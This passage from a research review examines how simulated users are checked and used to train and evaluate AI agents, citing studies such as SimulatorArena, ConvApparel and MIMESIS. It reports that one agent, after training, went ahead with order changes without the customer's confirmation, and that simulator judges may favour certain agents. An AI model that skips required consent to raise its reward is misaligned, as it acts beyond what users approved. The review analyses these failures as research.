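The agent's reward can't replace this check because it doesn't show how often the simulated user breaks its instructions. In telecom, the agent earned 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated user, but Sonnet broke its instructions in more than half of the episodes and GPT-4.1-mini in about a quarter.

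The most common violation was early disclosure, with 480 cases. It lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, and in the median comparison the success rate was slightly higher. The reward depends mainly on the final state of the database or device, so a customer who volunteers a phone number only helps the agent reach that state sooner, while one who gives up on the goal or accepts a forbidden outcome changes it. There were only 134 cases of this second kind, but they lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

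The agent took a shorter route in successful episodes with early disclosure, making 1.06 fewer tool calls and asking 0.26 fewer questions. Because disclosure was not randomized, these episodes may also have involved easier tasks, but the pattern held for all seven customers.

The score depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria before use, but if Opus misunderstood an instruction when writing them, it would probably make the same mistake when grading. In the human audit, one author read ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments.

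A mechanical check in telecom shows some of what the grading misses. The customer has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the logs record every use. In 54 of 658 conversations the customer skipped a required action, and 23 of those 54 still passed every criterion. Including this check would lower the telecom scores by 0.009 to 0.070 without changing the ranking.

Jain and Sandhu recommend choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches a required UFS. For 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, Gemma 31B would cost about $1,100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about $3,600. Gemini's advantage of 0.019 is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.03, so these results don't justify spending the extra $2,500 or so.

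### Agreeing with people's ratings

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still poorly predict which assistant people prefer. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing a document. The workers rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the worker's part with the same assistant on the same task, and GPT-4o also rated the assistant in the new conversation.

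Simulated students given a plain prompt wrote 89.5 words per message, while real students wrote 15.5. Dou and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a profile of the person it was imitating, covering traits such as message length, requests for clarification and reactions to feedback. They measured agreement with people's ratings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding profiles raised ρ from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

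Those figures come from 27 groups, made by dividing each assistant's conversations into three difficulty levels or document types. The results change if the same ratings are compared one conversation at a time or averaged for each assistant.

| Ratings compared across | Tutoring, plain prompt | Tutoring, best profile | Documents, plain prompt | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
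| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The plain prompt already ranked the nine tutors almost perfectly, so a developer who only wanted to know which tutor was best would have gained nothing from the profiles. Neither method ranked the document assistants well, but seven of the nine had similar average human ratings, between 8.45 and 8.82. People also disagreed with each other: 42 per cent of pairs who used the same assistant on the same topic gave ratings more than a point apart. The simulator could still separate weak assistants from the rest. With the full profile, the correlation between simulated and human ratings is 0.93 when computed on scores instead of ranks.

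It's also unclear how much the profiles help. In document writing, the correlation was 0.71 when the simulator was told roughly how long its messages should be, as high as with the full profile. More seriously, Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulator then had to reproduce. The profiles describe, among other things, how the person expresses frustration, so someone annoyed by a bad assistant could get an irritable profile, and the simulated user would then make that assistant look bad again. Profiles taken from the same person's conversations with other assistants would avoid this.

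Simulators that sounded more human didn't reliably agree better with people's ratings. In tutoring, the simulator whose conversations were hardest for a judge to tell from human ones had a correlation of 0.63 with those ratings. The simulator with the highest correlation, 0.77, was easier to distinguish from a person. A developer comparing assistants should therefore not choose a simulator by how human it sounds.

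### Reacting to a bad agent

People change their behaviour when an agent is unhelpful, but a simulator built from conversations with a good agent may not. That would be a problem when testing an early version that makes many mistakes. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two shopping assistants, one good and one deliberately bad. Its 897 participants held 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad assistant. This assistant was prompted to misread keywords subtly, ask tangential questions and add fun facts, and its product search used only part of the information about each item. The rate of reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and reported satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

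The team compared three simulators based on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on what human shoppers wrote. In the main test, all three simulators talked to the bad assistant, but the examples and fine-tuning data came only from conversations with the good one.

Meshi and colleagues compared each simulator's behaviour with people's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For turns per conversation, this is the largest difference between the simulator and people in the share of conversations that ended within any given number of turns. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

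| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Prompt only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Stating a preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The simulator with examples was closer to people than the prompted simulator on 10 of 11 measures, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 9. Both were still far from people on some measures. By comparison, two groups of people using the good assistant differed by no more than 0.10 on any measure.

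A simulator fine-tuned on conversations with both assistants was further from people when it talked to the bad one, at 0.67 for turns and 0.44 for stating preferences. This is odd, because more relevant data should have helped. Differences between training runs may be large enough to affect these comparisons, so it would be sensible to repeat the fine-tuning before relying on such a result.

A small distance in the table also doesn't prove that a simulator adapts to the assistant. One that is always irritable might happen to match people who are talking to a bad assistant. The tester needs conversations with both the good and the bad assistant, and should compare how the simulator's behaviour changes between them with how people's behaviour changes. Meshi and colleagues report that their simulators with examples and fine-tuning became more frustrated with the bad assistant and accepted fewer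 of its recommendations.

However, a language-model judge rated the frustration, and it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Its ratings of individual conversations had a correlation of only 0.17 with participants' own reports. Other people who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.12. A transcript apparently doesn't reveal much about how satisfied a particular person was, so this check is more useful for averages than for single conversations.

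The team also trained a detector to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It gave the simulated conversations an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human. Even a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs was right 92 per cent of the time. The detector's scores were similarly low for all three simulators, so they give a developer little help in choosing one.

### Planting faults to test the checks

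A check is worth running only if its score falls when the simulated user gets worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues at UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026). They are not the team behind the User-Sim Index. They started from real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent's help. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and GPT-5.6 Terra played that user in a new session with an agent. The team then repeated the session with one of ten faults planted in the simulated user.

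| Planted fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly |
| Leftover dissatisfaction | Stays unhappy with any agent, because the profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a personality trait |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results that have errors or missing parts |
| Early stop | Leaves after about half the original number of turns |
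| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
| Changed goal | Asks for a plausible but different product |
| Forgotten constraints | Loses the list of hard requirements after the opening message |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes for the agent |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening message |

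Zhou, Hsu and colleagues counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a suite gave the faulty sessions a reliably lower score. Of the ten faults, measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six, as did those adapted from SWE-Together, a benchmark of reconstructed coding sessions. Measures adapted from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. The team's own suite detected all ten. It checks whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether their behaviour as a group matches that of real users, and whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, constraints and persona.

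The count makes the new suite look better than it is. The team both chose the faults and designed the suite, and the suite's eight main measures gave it more chances to detect a fault than the older suites had with three to six. SimulatorArena's measures were also designed for tutoring and document writing, not for long sessions with agents that build software.

Favouritism was the one fault that all three older suites missed. It's easy to overlook because each conversation can seem reasonable by itself, and only comparing how the simulated user treats different agents reveals the bias. It could arise without being deliberately planted if a model prefers agents built on the same model. In the new suite, favouritism lowered agreement with the reference ranking by 0.04, which counted as a detection. SimulatorArena's measure fell by 0.03, but the interval just reached zero, so this counted as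 a miss.

A harder test separates the new suite from the older ones more clearly. It measured how often each suite scored a clean set of sessions above a set in which the simulated user always favoured one chosen agent. The new suite did so 99 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the best measure from the older suites. But when the simulated user favoured that agent in only a tenth of its sessions, the new suite's figure fell to 55 per cent, barely above chance, so none of these suites can be trusted to find mild favouritism.

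VISTA's measures should have penalized simulated users who approved broken work, but they almost always gave these users better scores than users who did not, probably because a user who accepts everything never contradicts its profile. The new suite's group-level measures detected this fault when every session contained it, but did no better than chance when half or fewer of the sessions did.

Those group-level measures also missed the early stop. The unaltered simulated users talked longer than real people, so cutting their conversations short made the average length more realistic. SWE-Together detected this fault easily because it checks how many of the original user's requests come up in the new session.

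On single sessions, the best measure in the new suite rated a clean session above a faulty one only 62 per cent of the time. Some of the suite's verdicts are also debatable. In one session, a real user wanted to start a YouTube channel, asked the agent for ideas and chose alternate history. The simulated user asked a different agent for ideas and chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping the goal, while Zhou, Hsu and colleagues present the session as a failure that their own judge caught. But the real user started without a topic in mind and might well have chosen differently after hearing different suggestions.

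The team then used its suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none led at all three levels. Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile came closest to real users' behaviour as a group, and GPT-5.6 Terra with a profile was best at preserving individual users. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents most accurately, placing 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the reference ranking, compared with 26 for Sonnet 5. With only nine agents, a difference of four pairs is weak evidence. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both these and the simulated users' reactions. If that judge favours one agent's style, both rankings will share the bias and their agreement will look better than it should.

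### Choosing a check for the purpose

For a benchmark with written instructions, the most useful check is a list of criteria like those in UserProxyBench and a program that confirms the simulated user took the actions it claimed. One model should write the criteria, and another should grade the simulated user against them. Early disclosure should be scored separately because it can hide other differences between simulators. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth to third among the seven simulators, and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last.

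Before using a simulated user to compare agents, the developer should collect human ratings for a few of them and check whether the simulated user ranks them in the same order. The set should include agents of similar quality, since even a crude simulator can rank a very weak one correctly. It's also worth repeating the comparison with a simulated user from another company. If each simulated user ranks its own company's agents higher than the other does, favouritism is a likely cause.

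To estimate an agent's success rate with real customers, a developer has to test it in conversations with people on the same tasks, as in the τ-bench studies, because none of these checks can provide that estimate. A simulator intended for training should at least react sensibly to a bad agent and wait to be asked before giving information, but the decisive test is whether an agent trained with it does better with people.

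Before relying on any check, a developer can test it with little effort by giving the simulated user a deliberate fault. For example, the developer can instruct the simulated user to approve everything, run a few dozen conversations, and see whether the check's score falls. If it doesn't, a high score from that check is no evidence that the simulated user detects bad work.

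## Training against a simulated user so that the gain carries over to people

Researchers trained dialogue systems against simulated users before they began using language models as the simulators. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian, Wang and Yu (2019) built six simulated users and trained a dialogue system with each. They then tested each system with the other simulators and with people. In the same year, Carroll and others trained agents for a cooperative cooking game. Suh and colleagues cite that work as evidence that an agent trained with a model of human play can coordinate with people, whereas agents trained with each other may settle on conventions that people can't follow.

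### Four assistants that differ only in their training user

Suh and colleagues applied this idea to language-model assistants. They trained four assistants from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm. Only the simulated user differed, and all the simulated users were built on the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Training user | Opening message | Later messages |
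|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Written by the model | Model told to play a person who makes little effort and some mistakes |
| Prompted, real opening | Copied from a real conversation | Same instructions |
| Prompted, personas | Copied from a real conversation | Model sometimes told to be impatient, wander off topic or type carelessly |
| Fine-tuned | Copied from a real conversation | Model fine-tuned on what real users wrote |

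The real messages came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's chatbots. The fine-tuned user was trained on about 269,000 of them. Each assistant then trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations with at most five user messages each.

In the cross-evaluation, every assistant talked to every simulated user. The team also added a second simulated user, which was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations and had not been used to train any assistant. The table shows each assistant's gain over the untrained assistant when both talked to the same test user.

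| Test user | Untrained score | Gain, prompted | Gain, real opening | Gain, personas | Gain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Prompted, real opening | 63.3 | 19.6 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Prompted, personas | 63.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

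A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training user would see gains of 20.0, 23.5, 20.7 and 21.6 points, and would probably pick the assistant that gained 23.5. But that assistant keeps only 58 per cent of its gain when tested with the second fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the plain prompted user keeps 60 per cent, the one trained with personas keeps 76 per cent, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user keeps its whole gain.

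That last result slightly overstates how well the gain carries over. The second fine-tuned user had the same base model and training recipe as the first, and its data came from the same website, so it tests whether the gain carries over to new conversations more than to a new kind of simulator. The same assistant also scored highest with all three prompted users, which is better evidence because none of them were used in its training.

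### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant picked a topic and wrote with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message, side by side. The participant chose the better answer and explained why, and the conversation continued from that answer.

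The comparison included only three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the prompted user, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user. At least 90 people judged each pair.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted-user assistant against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Fine-tuned-user assistant against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
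| Fine-tuned-user assistant against prompted-user assistant | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

The assistant trained with the prompted simulated user gained 20.0 points with that user, 12.0 points with the fine-tuned simulated user, and nothing detectable with people. These results don't establish a decline from 20 to 12 to 0, because judge points and win rates are different scales and the study could have missed a small effect.

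The other assistant's results give a rough conversion from judge points to win rate. It gained 21.6 points with the fine-tuned user and won 58.1 per cent of choices, 8.1 percentage points above an even split. If preference grows in proportion to judge points, a gain of 12.0 should give 8.1 × 12.0 ÷ 21.6 = 4.5 percentage points above even, a win rate of 54.5 per cent, which the confidence interval just includes. A gain of 20.0 should give 57.5 per cent, which the interval excludes. People's choices therefore contradict the 20.0-point gain the developer would have seen in training, but they don't clearly contradict the 12.0-point gain from the cross-evaluation.

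The 58.1 per cent figure may not apply beyond writing, the only kind of task on which Suh and colleagues tested people. In their automatic tests, the choice of training user mattered most for creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding. A similar study with programmers might therefore find no preference.

The design may also have hidden some of the benefit. The conversation continued from whichever answer the participant chose, so each assistant often had to build on the other's work. An assistant that asked a question that would have helped two turns later got credit only if the participant immediately preferred the question to a finished draft.

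### Whether the judges explain the remaining gain

If the assistant trained with the prompted user was no better for people, the most likely explanation for its 12.0-point gain with the fine-tuned user is the judges. Suh and colleagues describe the cross-evaluation scores as the judge scores from their training set-up, which implies that the same two models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, supplied the rewards in training and the scores in this test. An assistant that had learned to produce responses that those two models score highly would keep part of its gain with any user.

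The participants' comments fit that explanation. They often praised the prompted-user assistant for complete drafts and clean structure, but also called it stiff and heavy on bullet points. A language-model judge may reward the structure without penalizing the stiffness.

But the shared judges can't explain why some assistants gained more than others. All four had the same opportunity to learn what the judges liked, yet with the second fine-tuned user, one gained 11.9 points and another gained 21.7.

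Suh and colleagues provide partial evidence by testing the assistant on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real WildChat conversations that they kept out of training. The assistant reads each conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three judges that had played no part in training (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements, and their majority verdict decides each requirement.

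The untrained assistant met 51.1 per cent of the requirements, the prompted-user assistant 53.6 per cent and the fine-tuned-user assistant 61.5 per cent. The prompted-user assistant therefore gained 2.5 points over the untrained one, about a quarter of the fine-tuned-user assistant's 10.4-point gain. In the cross-evaluation with the fine-tuned user, its gain was more than half as large as the fine-tuned-user assistant's. The prompted-user assistant thus loses more of its apparent improvement when the judges change, which would be expected if some of that improvement was specific to the training judges.

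But WildBench also changes the task, from holding a conversation to writing one reply. A cleaner test would have the three new judges score the stored conversations from the cross-evaluation, including the untrained assistant's. Suh and colleagues have released their simulated conversations, so other researchers could run this test without training any models.

### How a policy exploits a predictable user

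A policy can learn behaviour that earns a high reward only because the simulated user always reacts in the same way. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found an example of this when they trained an agent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent should get the customer's agreement before changing an order. When they deleted the customer's "yes" from some conversations, the untrained agent asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead without it 18 per cent of the time. After training with a cooperative simulated customer, the agent went ahead 78 per cent of the time.

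The reward depends only on the final database, so when a simulated customer nearly always agrees, waiting for confirmation uses up a turn without increasing the reward. An agent that learned to skip confirmation would place an unapproved order when a real customer had second thoughts.

*Sampling temperature* controls how randomly a language model picks its words, so it can be used to vary how predictable a simulated user is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest word, and at 1 it picks words in proportion to their probability. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The training reward rose faster and reached a higher level at 0.1. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer on τ²-bench, the performance of the agent trained at 0.1 deteriorated, while the agent trained at 1.0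 held up.

The evidence for overfitting is that the training reward and the test result moved in opposite directions. The higher training reward alone would prove little, since a steadier customer may make fewer random mistakes and so be easier to serve. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints from its training customer. It may instead have met too few kinds of reply to learn how to handle others, and the curves would look the same in either case.

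Their main result deserves the same suspicion. Their 32-billion-parameter agent scored 79.5 per cent on τ²-bench, compared with 40.7 per cent for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both tests and in training, so some of the 38.8-point gain might disappear with a different model in that role. The comparison with GPT-5, which scored 80.0 per cent, is even less direct because GPT-4.1 played the customer in its test.

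Predictability can matter more as a conversation goes on. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the one trained on real openings and prompted replies. In tests with the prompted user, the gap between them stayed about the same regardless of conversation length. In tests with the fine-tuned user, both scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the assistant trained on prompted replies fell faster. It had not been trained on such follow-up messages, and a weak answer to one makes the next harder to handle. A test of one or two turns would miss much of this effect.

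### A home advantage that disappeared

An agent doesn't always do best with the simulated user it trained with. In a preliminary experiment, Bao and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-4B agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks with either OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the customer. They tested both agents with both customers after four passes through the training tasks and again after eight.

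| Training customer | Passes | Success with gpt-oss-20b (%) | Success with gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |

After four passes, each agent scored higher than the other when tested with the simulated customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points when the smaller model played the customer and 8.8 when the larger model did. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger model was 3.0 points ahead when the smaller model played the customer, and the two agents tied when the larger model did.

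It isn't clear that there was an advantage in the first place. Each figure comes from 102 conversations (34 tasks, three times each), so its standard error is about 5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two figures is about 7 points. The team trained each agent only once and treats the result as showing no stable advantage for either customer.

This doesn't contradict the *LOGIGEN* result, because the two training customers there differed in how predictable they were, while two models from the same family may play the customer in much the same way. It helps to test more than one checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent from some point in training). Someone who tested only after four passes could have reported overfitting to the simulator, but a test after eight would have found none.

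### Which remedies people have tested

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a training gain carry over to people. Of the methods in this table, these studies tested only the first with people.

| Remedy | Who tested the trained agent |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the simulated user on human messages | 283 people, other simulated users, WildBench |
| Real opening messages with prompted replies | Other simulated users, WildBench |
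| Personas | Other simulated users, WildBench |
| A larger simulated user | WildBench |
| More random sampling | Another simulated user |
| Removing parts of the user's replies | The same simulated user, with more or less removed |
| MIMESIS, a simulator trained for realistic behaviour | Nine other simulated users |

Even the first entry combines two changes, because the prompted user in the human study wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned user started from real ones. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning on the 57.3 per cent preference from that of the openings. The WildBench results allow a rough separation of the two effects.

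| Training user | Requirements met (%) | Win rate against untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1 | – |
| Prompted, 14B | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Prompted, real opening, 14B | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Prompted, personas, 14B | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Prompted, personas, newer 14B model | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Prompted, personas, newer 32B model | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5 | 68.4 |
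| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8 | 75.0 |
| No simulated user, real conversations only | 61.0 | 67.9 |

At the same model size, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 7.9 points more of the requirements than the one trained with the prompted user. Real first messages account for 3.0 of those points and fine-tuned replies for the other 4.9. Anyone with real first messages can therefore get a useful part of the benefit without training a simulator.

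Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once, so their error margins don't include variation between training runs, which is a concern for differences of 3 or 4 points. However, they repeated the main comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same order, from 36.1 per cent with the prompted user, through 37.8 and 39.1, to 42.9 with the fine-tuned one.

### Personas and larger models

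Personas added 1.1 points on WildBench. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone only 51.0 per cent of the time, which could be due to chance. But with the second fine-tuned user, personas raised the gain from 13.6 to 15.7 points. Personas seem to help somewhat with unfamiliar users, but they don't replace human data.

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so when simulated users have personas, all attempts in a group should face the same one. Suppose an assistant gives two equally good answers, but the conversation with an impatient user scores 6 and the one with a patient user scores 8. If both attempts were in the same group, the first would get a negative advantage and the second a positive one, and the assistant would be trained on the users' patience rather than the quality of its answers. Suh and colleagues therefore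 kept the persona fixed within each group and changed it between groups.

Making the prompted user larger didn't reliably help. The 32-billion-parameter version raised the share of requirements met from 57.7 to 59.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. A larger model writes more fluently, but greater fluency doesn't make a simulated user more like a real one. Enlarging the fine-tuned user from 7 to 14 billion parameters also made little difference, but going to 32 billion brought a clear improvement. The assistant trained against the 32-billion version beat the one trained against the 14-billion version 56.8 per cent of the time.

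The team set the temperature to 0.7 for every simulated user, so more random sampling doesn't explain the fine-tuned users' advantage. Raising the temperature makes a prompted model's wording more varied, but the replies still come from the model's existing distribution of customer replies. This may protect against the narrow tricks in the *LOGIGEN* experiment without making the simulated customer more lifelike.

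### The cost and limits of fine-tuning on human messages

Computing power is not the main obstacle. Suh and colleagues needed about 120 A100 GPU-hours to fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter simulated user, and about 600 to train each assistant with reinforcement learning. Of the eight GPUs used for reinforcement learning, two trained the assistant, two ran the simulated user and four ran the judges.

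The human data is harder to get, since a developer of a booking agent would need conversations between people and booking agents. A user model trained on general chatbot conversations would simulate τ-bench's customers poorly, because it has learned to act on a one-line summary of what the user wants and struggles with long, detailed instructions.

A fine-tuned simulator can also become outdated during training. It learned from people's responses to the assistants of 2023 and 2024. As the new assistant's behaviour changes, conversations reach situations missing from that data, where the simulator's replies may become unrealistic and open to exploitation. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, but an assistant can't learn the value of an early question if the conversation ends before the answer becomes useful. They also suggest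 periodically collecting new human conversations and retraining the simulator.

The last row of the WildBench table raises the question of whether the simulated user was needed at all. Suh and colleagues trained the assistant in that row on real conversations, having it write the next reply at each point and rewarding that reply alone. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned user, and won 49.3 per cent of direct comparisons between the two.

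WildBench favours this method because it tests what the assistant practised in training, which was writing one reply to a real conversation. In full conversations with the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher. Nobody compared the two assistants in conversations with people. A developer who has enough conversations to fine-tune a simulator should also train this simpler assistant, because the simulator is worthwhile only if it teaches things that help over several turns.

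### Withholding information on purpose

If real users leave things out, an obvious remedy is to train agents with simulated users who do the same. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing random sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the marker "inaudible" before the agent saw them. The model playing the customer, gpt-oss-120b, was not told that anything was missing. This isolates the effect of losing information, whereas a prompt asking for vague answers may also change the customer's goals.

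The team trained agents with complete replies, with replies missing 20 per cent of their sentences, and with replies missing 40 per cent. It used τ²-bench's retail tasks and ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. These are the success rates of the Qwen3.5-4B agents.

| Training replies | τ²-bench, complete (%) | τ²-bench, 40% removed (%) | ToolWOZ, complete (%) | ToolWOZ, 40% removed (%) |
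|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% removed | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% removed | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

The agent trained on complete replies scored 12.7 points lower on τ²-bench and 10.9 lower on ToolWOZ when replies were missing information. Training on incomplete replies recovered almost none of this loss. The largest improvement with 40 per cent removed was 2.5 points, from 74.6 to 77.1, while three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. On τ²-bench, agents trained on incomplete replies also did worse than the agent trained on complete ones when customers gave complete replies.

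On τ²-bench, the agent trained on replies with 40 per cent removed scored 6.8 points lower than the agent trained on complete replies when no sentences were missing, and 2.0 points lower when some were. Its score dropped by 7.8 points between the two conditions, compared with 12.7 for the other agent, so a report that gives only the size of the drop may make agents trained this way appear more robust.

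Getting the agent to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. On ToolWOZ, a prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a deletion, but success hardly changed. The team also replayed 150 conversations from a point where a deletion seemed to have removed something important. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points, while making the agent ask the customer once to repeat it raised the reward by 4.5. An audit later found that 45 of the 150 cases were mislabelled, and in the remaining 105 a single request recovered only a quarter of the loss.

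Bao and colleagues concluded that the training signal was too coarse. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn in which the agent asks for a missing date and a turn in which it repeats a failed search are rewarded alike. Their alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write a short private note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The algorithm finds turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation, and compares how those attempts ended:

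step advantage = (discounted reward of this turn − average for turns in the same situation) ÷ standard deviation of the task's rewards

The discounted reward is the conversation's final reward multiplied by 0.95 for each turn still to come, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one. In the team's invented example, three attempts reach a point where the agent doesn't know the day of a restaurant booking. In two of them the agent asks for the day and succeeds, and in the third it books without asking and fails. The discounted rewards have an average of 0.544 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the turn where the agent books without asking gets (0 − 0.544) ÷ 0.5 = −1.09. Adding the failed conversation's ordinary advantage of −1 brings that turn's total to −2.09.

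With 40 per cent of sentences removed from replies in both training and testing, the 4B agent's success rate on ToolWOZ was 74.8 per cent with GRPO and 81.5 per cent with STAGPO. The 2B agent's rate was 72.0 per cent with GRPO and 76.8 per cent with STAGPO. The team says that this makes training with incomplete replies useful. However, when STAGPO trained the agents on complete replies and the test still removed 40 per cent of sentences, the 4B agent reached 80.8 per cent and the 2B agent 72.9, so most of the 4B agent's gain came from the algorithm. Training on incomplete replies added 0.7 points for the 4B agent and 3.9 for the 2B agent, which could be due to differences between training runs.

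Training with more realistic users may still help, despite these results. The "inaudible" marker showed the agent exactly where something was missing, whereas a real customer who forgets to mention a second passenger leaves no marker. The simulated customer's opening message also always arrived complete. The experiment does show that making a simulated user harder to serve isn't enough to make the agent better at serving difficult users.

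### A simulator trained for the job

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) combined fine-tuning with deliberately difficult behaviour. They first trained a simulator to predict users' next messages in real conversations. They then trained it on a collection in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so that it learned to form a private thought before writing. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 habits found in that collection, such as withholding a requirement, changing requirements along the way and not answering a clarifying question.

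They froze the finished simulator, trained an agent with it across eight environments, and compared that agent with one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The agent trained with the frozen simulator did better with all nine simulated users that had not been used in its training. Testing with nine users is broader than testing with a single other simulator, but if the nine resemble each other, the results are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be.

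The team also used the simulator's private thoughts as a training signal. After each reply from the agent, a coach model turns the simulator's thought and next message into a short note on what the user needed. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates the words of the original reply, and the agent learns from those ratings. The finished agent sees only the conversation. This method improved results with all nine test users too, so the agent had evidently not just learned the preferences of one simulator.

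Phan and colleagues motivate their work with a comparison that may exaggerate the gap between real and simulated users. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with real users and on 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when one of three leading commercial models plays the user. Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6 per cent with real users, but their agent was the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the 20-point difference comes from a better agent.

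The advantage measured across nine simulated users is still a prediction about people, and testing it need not be expensive. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, about $2,830 before recruitment fees, to compare three assistants. With roughly 90 people per pair of assistants, such a study can reliably detect a win rate of about 56 per cent. Detecting 54.5 per cent, the rate expected in their case if the gain carried over only partly, would take nearly twice as many people.

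## Training on written feedback from one model and testing with another's

A second model can also act as a teacher. It reads the agent's answer and writes a correction or hint, which the agent uses in its next attempt. Researchers usually call the agent the *student*. As with a simulated customer, any improvement may depend on which model was the teacher.

### One problem, two attempts

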